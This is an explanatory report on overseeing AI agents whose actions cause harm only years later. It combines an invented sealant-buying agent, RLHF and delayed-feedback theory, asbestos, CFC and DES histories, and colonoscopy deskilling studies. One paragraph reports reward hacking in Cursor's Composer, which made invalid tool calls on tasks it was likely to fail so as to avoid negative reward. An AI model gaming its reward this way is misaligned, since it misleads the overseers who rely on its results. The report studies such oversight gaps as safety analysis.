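# Overseeing AI actions whose harms appear years later

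## The feedback window and harms that appear after it

Most oversight of AI systems happens soon after the system acts. A person clicks to allow an action, a rater compares two answers, or a program checks whether a piece of code runs, and each gives a verdict within seconds or, at the slowest, months. Some actions cause harm years later. By then the overseer (the person, institution or AI system that approves, rates or rewards an action) has already given a verdict, and any training that used it is over. This problem predates AI. Manufacturers sold asbestos and ozone-depleting CFCs for decades before regulators acted, and much of the evidence on handling slow harms comes from chemicals, medicines and environmental law.

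The *feedback window* is the period after an action during which its results can still affect the rating, reward or approval it receives. *Latency* is the time between an action or exposure and the first appearance of the harm it causes. A *late harm* is one whose latency is longer than the feedback window. For example, if bad advice takes three weeks to make someone ill, the illness is a late harm if users rate the advice immediately, but not if they rate it after three months.

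### An agent that buys sealant

This report tests every remedy on the same invented example. A building firm uses an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it act) to choose and order the sealant for joints around windows and baths. Ninety days after each job, the firm rates the choice on price, setting time, leaks and complaints, and trains the agent on those ratings. One sealant is cheap, sets quickly and does not leak, but after twelve years it starts to break down and releases a toxic substance into the rooms.

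The first sign of harm appears twelve years after the job, about 48 times the length of the 90-day feedback window.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The program reads the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The reward depends only on the temperature, so the program would earn the same points even if the heater were slowly corroding.

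Nobody can write a rule that simple for what makes a good answer, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. The reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

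An RLHF rater judges the answer itself, usually before anyone has acted on it. Raters can therefore penalize harms they predict, even if those harms would appear after the feedback window closes. For example, a rater who already knows that a sealant turns toxic in year twelve can give a low score on the first day to an answer that recommends it. If the rater doesn't know this, nothing that happens in the next 90 days will reveal it.

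### Discounting a cost and leaving it out

Textbook reinforcement learning does have a place for delayed costs. The learner maximises the sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards and costs the further off they lie. With one step a day, twelve years is 4,380 steps. At γ = 0.999 a cost at that distance keeps about 1.25% of its weight, so a harm worth $1 million counts as $12,500. At γ = 0.99 the weight is less than one part in ten billion billion. A discount of 5% a year, by comparison, leaves 56%.

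RLHF usually sets the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting. But as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the sum of rewards contains no term for anything that happens afterwards. A harm that appears later therefore can't affect the decision however large it is, whereas a discounted harm still could if it were large enough. Developers can treat a conversation of many turns as one longer episode, but this still leaves out harms that appear after the conversation ends.

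Leaving a behaviour out of the reward can also encourage it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, which usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. The team at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. The team fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

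The building firm can end up in a similar position even if its agent doesn't try to trick it. If the ingredient that makes the sealant cheap and quick to set is also the one that breaks down, every round of ratings will push the agent towards the toxic product. If the two are unrelated, the ratings won't push it either way. The first case is more worrying because safer choices so often cost more at the start. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of historical case studies, observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short-term, while the costs of failing to act are usually diffuse and longer-term. A firm that rates its agent after 90 days records the whole cost of the safer sealant before any of the benefit appears.

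### "None" and "not yet"

Online advertisers have a mild version of the same problem, and statisticians have worked out its mathematics. A click follows an advertisement within seconds, but a sale may take hours or days. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of sales came within the first hour and about 13% came more than two weeks after the advertisement.

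In the model studied by Vernade and colleagues, each action has a probability θ of leading to an outcome, which arrives after a random delay. The learner can observe the outcome only if it arrives within m steps. If τ is the probability that the delay is at most m steps, the learner observes outcomes at the rate θτ. Until an outcome arrives, the learner cannot tell whether it is delayed or will never come. The researchers proved that in the long run this task is as hard as an ordinary learning problem in which every rate is multiplied by τ. When τ is small, the number of trials needed to tell two options apart grows roughly as 1/τ.

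An advertiser with a two-week window has a τ of about 0.87 and loses little information. For the sealant, τ is zero, so the observed rate of poisoning is zero for both the toxic product and the safe one, and no number of 90-day ratings will distinguish them. The statistical correction that works for sales also fails. It divides the outcomes observed so far by the number of trials whose outcomes should have arrived by now, which for the sealant is zero divided by zero. It also requires the learner to know how delays are distributed. Advertisers can estimate this from past sales, but a harm that has not yet appeared provides no past cases to estimate it from.

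A short window can still be sensible in other cases. *Budgeted Recommendation with Delayed Feedback* (2024) defines a cut-off as a fixed waiting period after which the learner discards any feedback. It recommends a cut-off where delays are long, because waiting indefinitely without updating can worsen bias and fill up storage. This is reasonable for sales, since late sales are much like early ones. The sealant's harm, however, has no early cases from which the learner could estimate the late ones.

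### Approving an action and approving a system

People can also oversee an AI outside training by approving a single action, such as one order of sealant, or a whole system, such as the agent's authority to place orders.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. If a harm appears late, users see nothing go wrong at the time and so have no cue to step in. System-level approval looks more like Cursor's release process, in which Jackson and colleagues run each new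 version of Composer through test suites and deploy it if they find no significant regressions.

If a firm mistakenly approves a purchasing agent, the error repeats until someone withdraws the approval, whereas mistakenly approving one order puts bad sealant into only one building. But a firm deciding whether to trust an agent with all its purchasing could justify a month of laboratory tests, which nobody would run for a single tube of sealant.

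Late harms also make it harder to tell which actions are reversible. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is reassuring mainly about immediate mistakes. An order for sealant would probably count as reversible because the firm can cancel it that afternoon, but if the harm appears twelve years later, the sealant is already in the walls. Claude also classified each call on its own, without the longer sequence of actions it belonged to.

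### Hidden, rare and cumulative harms

An overseer can miss a harm for reasons other than lateness, and it matters which, because the remedies differ.

Suppose the sealant gave off fumes from the first day and nobody measured the air. The harm would be immediate but hidden, and an air monitor would catch it well within the 90 days. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight, and warn that feedback sometimes masks errors. Their example is predictive policing, where software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes and the officers then record more crimes there. Since people may take years to notice a hidden harm, it can look like a late one in the records. A harm is hidden rather than late if someone could have found it by looking harder during the window. With a late harm, even the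 most careful inspection of the building and its residents on day 90 finds nothing, because nothing has happened to them yet. Only examining the cause, the sealant itself, could help.

Rare harms show up quickly when an agent acts at large scale, but scale does not make late harms appear any sooner. If one tube in 10,000 fails within a week, an agent that buys 10,000 tubes a day will produce about one failure a day, and three days' purchases give a 95% chance of at least one.

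Some harms build up from many small actions. Each joint might give off too little solvent to matter, while a hundred joints in one flat make the air unhealthy. A firm that rates joints one by one would pass them all. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, describe a writing assistant whose texts suit each team in an organisation but repeat very similar narrative structures across the organisation. Checking any single answer would not reveal this pattern. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents draws attention away from harms that accumulate through daily use, though it presents these as mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful.

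A cumulative harm can appear within the feedback window or after it. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and their users' well-being, reports families' accounts of weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, withdrawal and lost sleep, sometimes ending in an emergency. Harm like this develops too slowly to show up in a rating of one reply but well within a 90-day window, so rating a whole course of use would help. However, *Affective AI Safety* (2026) notes that long-term harms may differ in kind from short-term ones, because timescale affects what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it at all. If a person's expectations shift a little each month, it's hard to say when the harm first appeared, so latency is a rougher notion in many real cases than in the sealant example.

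### How many actions come before the evidence

The number of actions an agent takes before the first evidence of harm appears is its daily rate multiplied by the delay. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the harms appear after five years, it will have taken 10,000 × 365 × 5 = 18.25 million actions by then. If the harms appeared after one day, the number would be 10,000. Each further year that people spend noticing the pattern and arguing over its cause adds 3.65 million actions.

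Even if only one action in a thousand is harmful, the agent has taken 18,250 harmful actions by the day the evidence arrives, and only the earliest have shown their effects. Switching the agent off that day prevents new harmful actions, but the effects of the old ones will keep appearing for another five years unless someone can find and undo them.

The evidence may also concern a model that is no longer in use. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and at that pace it would release 8,760 versions in five years. Somebody would have to work out which earlier action caused the result. This problem, known as *credit assignment*, is hard even over short periods. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes agents that work for hours or days and whose only feedback is success or failure at the end. Such an agent can take needless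 risks and still finish its task, and the usual measures of success will not penalise it.

### What anyone could have known

Whether a remedy can reach a late harm depends heavily on what people knew, or could have found out, when the agent acted. The European Environment Agency distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under *uncertainty*, they have no adequate basis for the probabilities, and under *ignorance*, some of the outcomes have not occurred to them at all. The agency also separates ignorance at the point of decision from ignorance throughout society. Slides from a conference call held by CHE (2013), a network on health and the environment, make a related distinction between what is known and what could be known with the available tools. Together, these distinctions suggest sorting late harms into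 three cases.

In the first case, someone already foresees the harm. A chemist at the sealant manufacturer has watched the product break down and written a memo about it, but the building firm has never read it. The European Environment Agency calls this institutional ignorance and believes better communication can cure it. An overseer with the memo could reject the sealant before the first order, so the length of the feedback window is hardly the obstacle here.

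Other harms are unknown to everyone, but a feasible test would reveal them. A laboratory might heat and dampen the sealant for several weeks to imitate twelve years of ageing, but nobody has done so. A similar gap in testing persisted with BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists identified in British cattle in 1986. The government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, officials cited the absence of evidence for such transmission, though nobody was looking for it. The European Environment Agency calls this a classic case of "no evidence of harm" being misread as "evidence of no harm". Whether anyone runs the sealant test will depend partly on the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and who loses if there is none.

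That leaves harms nobody could have known of at the time. The sealant might break down through a reaction that no chemist has yet described, much as nobody had proposed before 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In such a case, no memo or known test exists. The European Environment Agency argues that decision-makers can still do better than guess, because they can often recognise that a substance is new, long-lasting or hard to recover before they know what damage it will do. The firm could know on the first day that its sealant was new and would be difficult to remove from a wall.

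The borders between these cases are blurry and shift over time. Whether a test is feasible depends on its price, and a test that is too expensive to be reasonable for one building firm may be affordable for a manufacturer that sells to thousands. Once a laboratory publishes a method for detecting the reaction, a test can reveal a harm that nobody could have known about before, so orders placed after that are a different kind of mistake from earlier ones.

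## How slow harms went unnoticed: asbestos, CFCs and DES

A mistake with late effects continues until four things have happened. The harm has appeared, someone has detected it, someone has traced it to its cause, and someone has acted. Each step takes time:

- *Latency*, defined earlier, ends with the first appearance of the harm.
- The *detection delay* runs from that first appearance until someone records the harm as out of the ordinary.
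- The *tracing delay* runs from that record until someone publishes evidence that identifies the cause.
- The *response delay* runs from that publication until someone with the power to restrict the cause does so.

If these four periods last L, D, T and R years, the mistake continues for L + D + T + R years. At a steady rate of use, shortening any of them by a year prevents the same number of harmful actions. If use is growing, it prevents more, because the year removed is the last one, when use is highest.

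Each delay has to be shortened in a different way. In the sealant example, only a test such as artificial ageing could reveal the harm before the twelve years of latency had passed. After year twelve, regular air measurements would shorten the detection delay. Without them, doctors might treat the residents' headaches as ordinary ones for years. To trace the cause, investigators would need a record of which product went into which wall, and a set of similar flats without it. Once the cause is known, the speed of the response depends on who can stop the orders and how much proof they demand.

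### Asbestos

Commercial mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, dates the first official warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs and described how the dust looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said that ten people had been working in the room when he started and that he was the only survivor. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

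Britain held an inquiry into industrial diseases that same year and left asbestos off the list. Murray told the inquiry that employers now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Nobody checked the story of the nine dead colleagues. The government's Factory Department looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action, although by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

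In the first proper health study, in 1930, two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. They found it in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in nobody with less than four. Because they examined only current employees, they missed anyone who had left through illness, so the true rates were probably higher. Britain introduced the world's first dust controls in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out people who used asbestos, such as insulation workers, whose exposure was often worse.

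Deane blamed the dust in 1898. If her report counts as tracing the harm to its cause, Britain knew the cause for 33 years before it regulated. If tracing required the 1930 study, the tracing took 32 years and the response took one. The second reading puts less blame on the government, but officials could have run such a study much earlier. According to Gee and Greenberg, long-term surveys of workers' health and dust exposure were possible when the first warnings appeared.

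Asbestos also causes two cancers, which take different lengths of time to appear. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years. Doctors reported cases in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers exposed for 20 or more years at a factory in Rochdale, England, had ten times the usual risk. Smoking made the link harder to prove in later studies. Asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about fivefold and smoking alone about tenfold, while the two together raised it more than fiftyfold.

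Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos. In 1960 two doctors in South Africa, Wagner and Sleggs, published the decisive evidence of the link with their colleagues. They had toured the mining districts and questioned the families and workmates of the dead to find out who had been near asbestos. Of 47 patients, 45 had been exposed, including some who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. Most experts accepted asbestos as the cause by 1964, but Britain adopted a full ban only in 1998.

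The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch estimate put the number of victims between 1969 and 2030 at 52,600. A ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them, so roughly two-thirds of the toll was due to the response delay.

The response to asbestos was slow despite strong evidence, partly because profits and jobs were at stake. The directors of the Rochdale company also tried to suppress Doll's findings. But the long latency of the disease gave employers another excuse. Dust levels fell over the decades, so each new study described workers who had breathed the dustier air of 20 or 30 years before, and employers could answer that conditions had since improved. Nobody could prove or disprove this for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".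 A study of the Rochdale factory presented at a New York conference in 1964 supported the view that controls had possibly eliminated the danger to life, although few of the workers could yet have spent 20 years under the new conditions.

Healthy survivors also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, but this overlooked those who had died of asbestos disease. Deane had described the same error in 1898 and asked for mortality statistics to correct it.

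### CFCs

CFCs came into use around 1930 as refrigerants and later as propellants in spray cans. They were stable and, by ordinary standards, less hazardous than the chemicals they replaced. *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page from the US atmospheric agency NOAA, reports that releases of the two main CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year by the early 1970s.

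In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The gases do not break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres high, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A toxicologist in 1930 could have tested CFCs on animals for years without finding this danger, because it came from a reaction in the stratosphere that nobody proposed for another 44 years.

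Scientists identified CFCs as a threat to ozone before anyone recognised the harm. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the severe seasonal loss of ozone now called the ozone hole. According to *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's 2001 case studies, the discovery was a by-product of an experiment with another purpose. A satellite programme built to monitor ozone had recorded major losses earlier, but detection was delayed because its analysts considered the readings suspect and set them aside.

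Historians disagree about whether governments acted quickly on CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1977 according to the European Environment Agency, or in 1978 according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The European Community made a voluntary agreement to limit production in 1979. Twenty countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted production, followed in September 1987.

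*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the environmental policy institute IGSD, calls the treaty an immediate global response to the 1974 warning. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* also describes action taken before the effects were felt. Mégie (2006), by contrast, stresses that the issue emerged in the early 1970s but international rules against the most serious effects came only in the mid-1980s. Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990) credits "good fortune rather than good judgement".

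The dates partly support both sides. Banning a popular spray propellant within four years, based on a chemical argument and before anyone had seen the damage, was remarkably fast compared with the response to asbestos. But most countries kept producing CFCs for other uses, and the treaty came thirteen years after the prediction and only two after the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments seem to have responded more strongly to visible harm than to the prediction.

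Restricting CFCs did not remove those already in the air, some of which last more than a century. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery would come 79 years after the 1987 treaty restricting CFCs, longer than the 57 years between their first use and the treaty.

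### DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that Charles Dodds and colleagues first made in 1938. It was cheap and unpatented, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. A fall in oestrogen is a consequence of miscarriage, but doctors then believed it was the cause, so they gave DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 1947.

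*The DES story*, Ibarreta and Swan's chapter in the 2001 report, describes a large trial published in 1953 that compared DES with a placebo and found no benefit. Doctors still went on prescribing the drug, and by one estimate 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States took it. In 1978, other researchers reanalysed the trial's data using methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

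In 1970 Arthur Herbst and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital reported seven young women with a rare vaginal cancer that the hospital had never seen in women so young. They then found an eighth patient and compared each of the eight with four similar women who did not have the cancer. Seven of the eight patients had mothers who took DES during the pregnancy, while none of the other 32 women's mothers did.

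Such a small study could be convincing because the pattern was so extreme. In seven of the groups of five women, exactly one woman had been exposed to DES, and each time she was the patient. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the exposed woman would be the patient one time in five in each group, and in all seven groups with probability (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Herbst's team published in April 1971, and a second study soon supported the finding. In November, less than two years after the first report of the cluster, the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy.

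Luck played a large part in linking DES to cancer. The cancer affected fewer than one in 1,000 daughters of women who took the drug. It appeared as a cluster at one Boston hospital because earlier researchers had tested DES there, so many local women had taken it. Ibarreta and Swan think the connection might never have emerged if the same seven patients had gone to several hospitals. Many more daughters had abnormalities of the womb or cervix and later problems with pregnancy. Doctors found these only because the cancer had given them a reason to look, and some of the changes show up only in a special examination.

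It is less clear for DES than for CFCs whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The European Environment Agency describes the effects on the next generation as a complete surprise. The exact cancer was unexpected, but Ibarreta and Swan cite reports of cancer in animals from 1938 onwards, and in 1948 a doctor who believed in the drug warned of possible latent effects on the infant's reproductive system.

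DES also shows that regulators can prevent a harm nobody has predicted by removing products that don't work. If the FDA had withdrawn approval in 1953 because the drug was ineffective, it would have prevented 18 years of exposure without knowing about the cancer. But this approach doesn't catch harmful products that do work. The toxic sealant works well for twelve years, so it would have passed a stricter check on its benefits.

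### Years on each delay

The table compares the cases. The start dates are the opening of the Canadian asbestos mines, the first use of CFCs and the FDA's approval of DES. Several figures are rough, especially those for mesothelioma, which are based on counting 40 years from 1879.

| Case | Latency | Detection delay | Tracing delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, Britain | at most 19 years, including detection (1879–1898) | included in latency | 32 years (1898–1930) | 1 year to dust rules (1931), 68 to a ban (1998) |
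| Mesothelioma, Britain | about 40 years | 20–30 years (to the 1940s) | 10–20 years (to 1960) | 38 years to a ban (1998) |
| CFCs, worldwide | about 50 years (1930–1980) | about 5 years (to 1985) | minus 11 years (predicted in 1974) | 13 years from the prediction (1987) |
| DES, United States | about 20 years | about 3 years (to 1970) | 1 year (to 1971) | 7 months |

The tracing delay for CFCs is negative because Molina and Rowland identified the cause eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Without that earlier research, scientists in 1985 would have had to start with an unexplained hole over the Antarctic and search for its cause.

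Latency took up most of the 24 years with DES, so officials could have saved very little time by acting faster after 1970. For asbestosis, latency and detection together account for at most 19 of the 119 years before the ban. A better early test might have helped with DES, but asbestosis mainly needed someone willing to collect the evidence and act on it.

### The two *Late lessons* reports

These histories come mainly from *Late lessons from early warnings*, two collections that the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in 2001 and 2013. The 2001 report contains 14 case studies. Its editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what authorities did or failed to do, what this cost, and what others could learn.

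The authors were experts, and many had taken part in the events they described. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had helped discover the ozone hole, and that Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. People with such experience know where the documents are, but they also have reason to see the warnings as clear and the officials as slow.

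For the 2013 report, the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health specialists co-founded by the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff. Outside experts reviewed the case studies. This second volume added older cases, such as lead in petrol, and disputed ones, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops, where nobody yet knew whether the warnings were right.

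Several of the 2001 editors' twelve lessons concern finding problems sooner by monitoring health and the environment over long periods, looking for blind spots, bringing different disciplines together, checking how people use a product in practice, and listening to workers and residents as well as specialists. Others concern the decision itself. Regulators should allow for effects nobody has thought of, examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks, compare alternatives, and take account of different groups' values. They should also stay independent of the industries they oversee and remove institutional obstacles to learning. The last lesson is to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern rather than wait indefinitely for more research.

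In these cases, people took a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, as British officials did with BSE. Dodds himself wrote in 1965 that nobody had run long-term toxicity tests on DES, yet in the same passage he was thankful that it had proved so non-toxic. The European Environment Agency suspects that people assumed evidence of any harm would emerge by itself, in time for them to correct it.

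Still, a failure to find harm can be good evidence of safety if the search was good enough. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a product is harmful or safe, and then runs a study that would detect the harm, if it exists, with probability q. If the study finds nothing, and a safe product would never raise a false alarm, the probability that the product is harmful falls from 50% to

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

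The probability of harm falls to about 17% if q = 0.8, which is reassuring, but stays at 50% if q = 0. A study that stops before the latency has passed has a q of zero, however many people it includes. In Selikoff's study of American insulation workers, the excess of lung cancer became clear only after 25 years of follow-up. The building firm's 90-day ratings also have a q of zero for the sealant.

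### What cases of harm can prove

Because the 2001 editors picked hazards that turned out to be real, their cases can show how often a warning came before a harm, but not what share of all warnings were followed by harm. A regulator needs to know that share to decide how seriously to take the next warning.

Even if most harmful products had early warnings, most early warnings may have been wrong. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 new products cause serious late harm, and 18 of those 20 had early warnings. If 18 of the 980 safe products also had warnings, half of all warnings were right. If 180 of the safe products had them, only 18 of 198 warnings were right, or about 9%. In either case, a historian who studies only the 20 harmful products will find that 90% of them had an early warning that somebody ignored.

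The European Environment Agency knew about this gap and wanted to include false alarms in its 2001 report. It invited industry representatives to propose some, but found none it considered suitable. The 2013 report adds a review of alleged false alarms. That helps, but a list of disputed regulations still leaves out mistaken warnings that never led to regulation. A fairer test would start from the warnings, for example by following every hazard British factory inspectors raised in 1898 forward in time. Deane's report that year covered asbestos and three other dusty trades.

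Hindsight also makes early warnings look more credible than they did at the time. An author who knows that asbestos kills can search the archives for the first person who said so and will read that person's report as a credible warning, whereas an official in 1898 had the same report among many others. The editors asked for judgements in "the spirit of the times", but authors cannot forget what they know about the outcome.

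The selection also leaves out harms that nobody ever found. If DES had caused a common cancer, or if the Boston patients had been scattered, DES might not be in the report at all. Historians see only the cases where someone eventually made the connection, so the delays in the table are probably shorter than those of slow harms in general. Leaving out undiscovered harms makes the world look too safe. This bias runs against the one from leaving out false alarms, which makes warnings look too reliable.

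Some conclusions hold despite the selection. Asbestos alone disproves the claim that serious harms always become apparent in time to be corrected. Comparisons within a case are also sound. After the evidence about DES became public in 1971, the United States acted in seven months, the Netherlands in three years and France in six, and Ibarreta and Swan cite use in Spain as late as 1983. The drug and the published studies were the same, so the differences must have come from how each country's institutions responded.

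But we cannot tell from the record how strong a warning should be before a regulator acts on it. That depends on how often warnings are wrong and on what is lost by restricting something harmless. The European Environment Agency accepts that too much precaution can be expensive, and that the lessons it draws do not remove uncertainty or the consequences of ignorance.

### What would change with AI

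None of these histories involves software, so applying them to AI is an inference. Three features of AI systems seem most likely to change the delays: developers can copy a system very quickly, they can log everything it does, and they often replace it within weeks or months.

Copying an AI agent doesn't shorten the delay before harm appears, but it greatly increases the number of harmful actions taken during that delay. If a building firm's agent handles 40 jobs a week and chooses a toxic sealant for each, it will have chosen it about 25,000 times by the first sign of harm 12 years later. If the developer sells the same agent to 1,000 similar firms, the total is 25 million. By contrast, CFC producers needed about two decades and many factories to increase releases from insignificant amounts to 700,000 tonnes a year.

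If an agent's choice is copied across many buildings, even a rare illness would produce many cases once the latency period has passed. But the patients would be spread over thousands of towns, so somebody would have to pool reports from many doctors. The DES cancer was noticed because its patients were close together. The agent's logs would not help much, because they record what the agent ordered, not whether a tenant had headaches twelve years later.

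Logs should help most with tracing. Wagner and Sleggs had to interview bereaved families about where people had worked decades before. Selikoff was refused access to company records and had to use a trade union's records instead. With an agent's purchase history, investigators could learn within minutes which flats contain the suspect sealant and when the builder applied it. This works only if someone keeps the logs for longer than the harm takes to appear, which was about 40 years for mesothelioma, and if outside investigators can see them. A developer that fears a lawsuit might be as unwilling to share its records as an asbestos company.

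Tracing a harm to its cause also requires people who were not exposed. Herbst's comparison was convincing because none of the 32 other women had been exposed to DES. If nearly every builder uses the same agent and it always picks the same sealant, there will be hardly any flats without that sealant to compare against. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) recommends diverse technologies mainly because diversity limits the harm from any one surprise. Using a variety of AI agents would also preserve a comparison group.

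Replacing agents quickly could shorten or lengthen the response delay. In the conclusions of its 2013 report, the European Environment Agency notes that owners of costly installations such as power stations want to recover their investment before they reduce a risk. A developer can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon, so once it accepts that a sealant is toxic, it can stop new orders almost at once. But the developer may be harder to persuade. The agency also observes that a technology has often changed by the time evidence of harm arrives, and that people then assume the new version is safe. Asbestos companies could make that argument once every few decades, as dust levels fell, while a developer that replaces its agent every month could always make it.

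That would sometimes be true, but manufacturers at first replaced asbestos with other fibrous minerals that shared some of its dangerous properties, including fibre size. These also proved harmful, though much less so. Similarly, a new agent trained on the same 90-day ratings would have the same reasons as the old one to order the cheap sealant.

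## Which AI actions have slow harms, and what has been measured

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody could yet have observed a chatbot harm that takes five years to appear. But researchers have followed people and products for between a few weeks and about three years, looking for loss of skill among professionals who work with AI, hidden problems in AI-written code, dependence on chatbots, and gradual changes in political opinion. The evidence is strongest for code and mixed for skills, and the best study of gradual persuasion found very little of it.

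### Loss of professional skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who get used to this help may search less well without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval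 1.6 to 10.5).

AI may not have caused all of that fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

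Two other studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

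The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, but their result is too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from roughly 23% to 31%, and a rate at the lower end would mean a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

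Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, doctors normally improve with practice over that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

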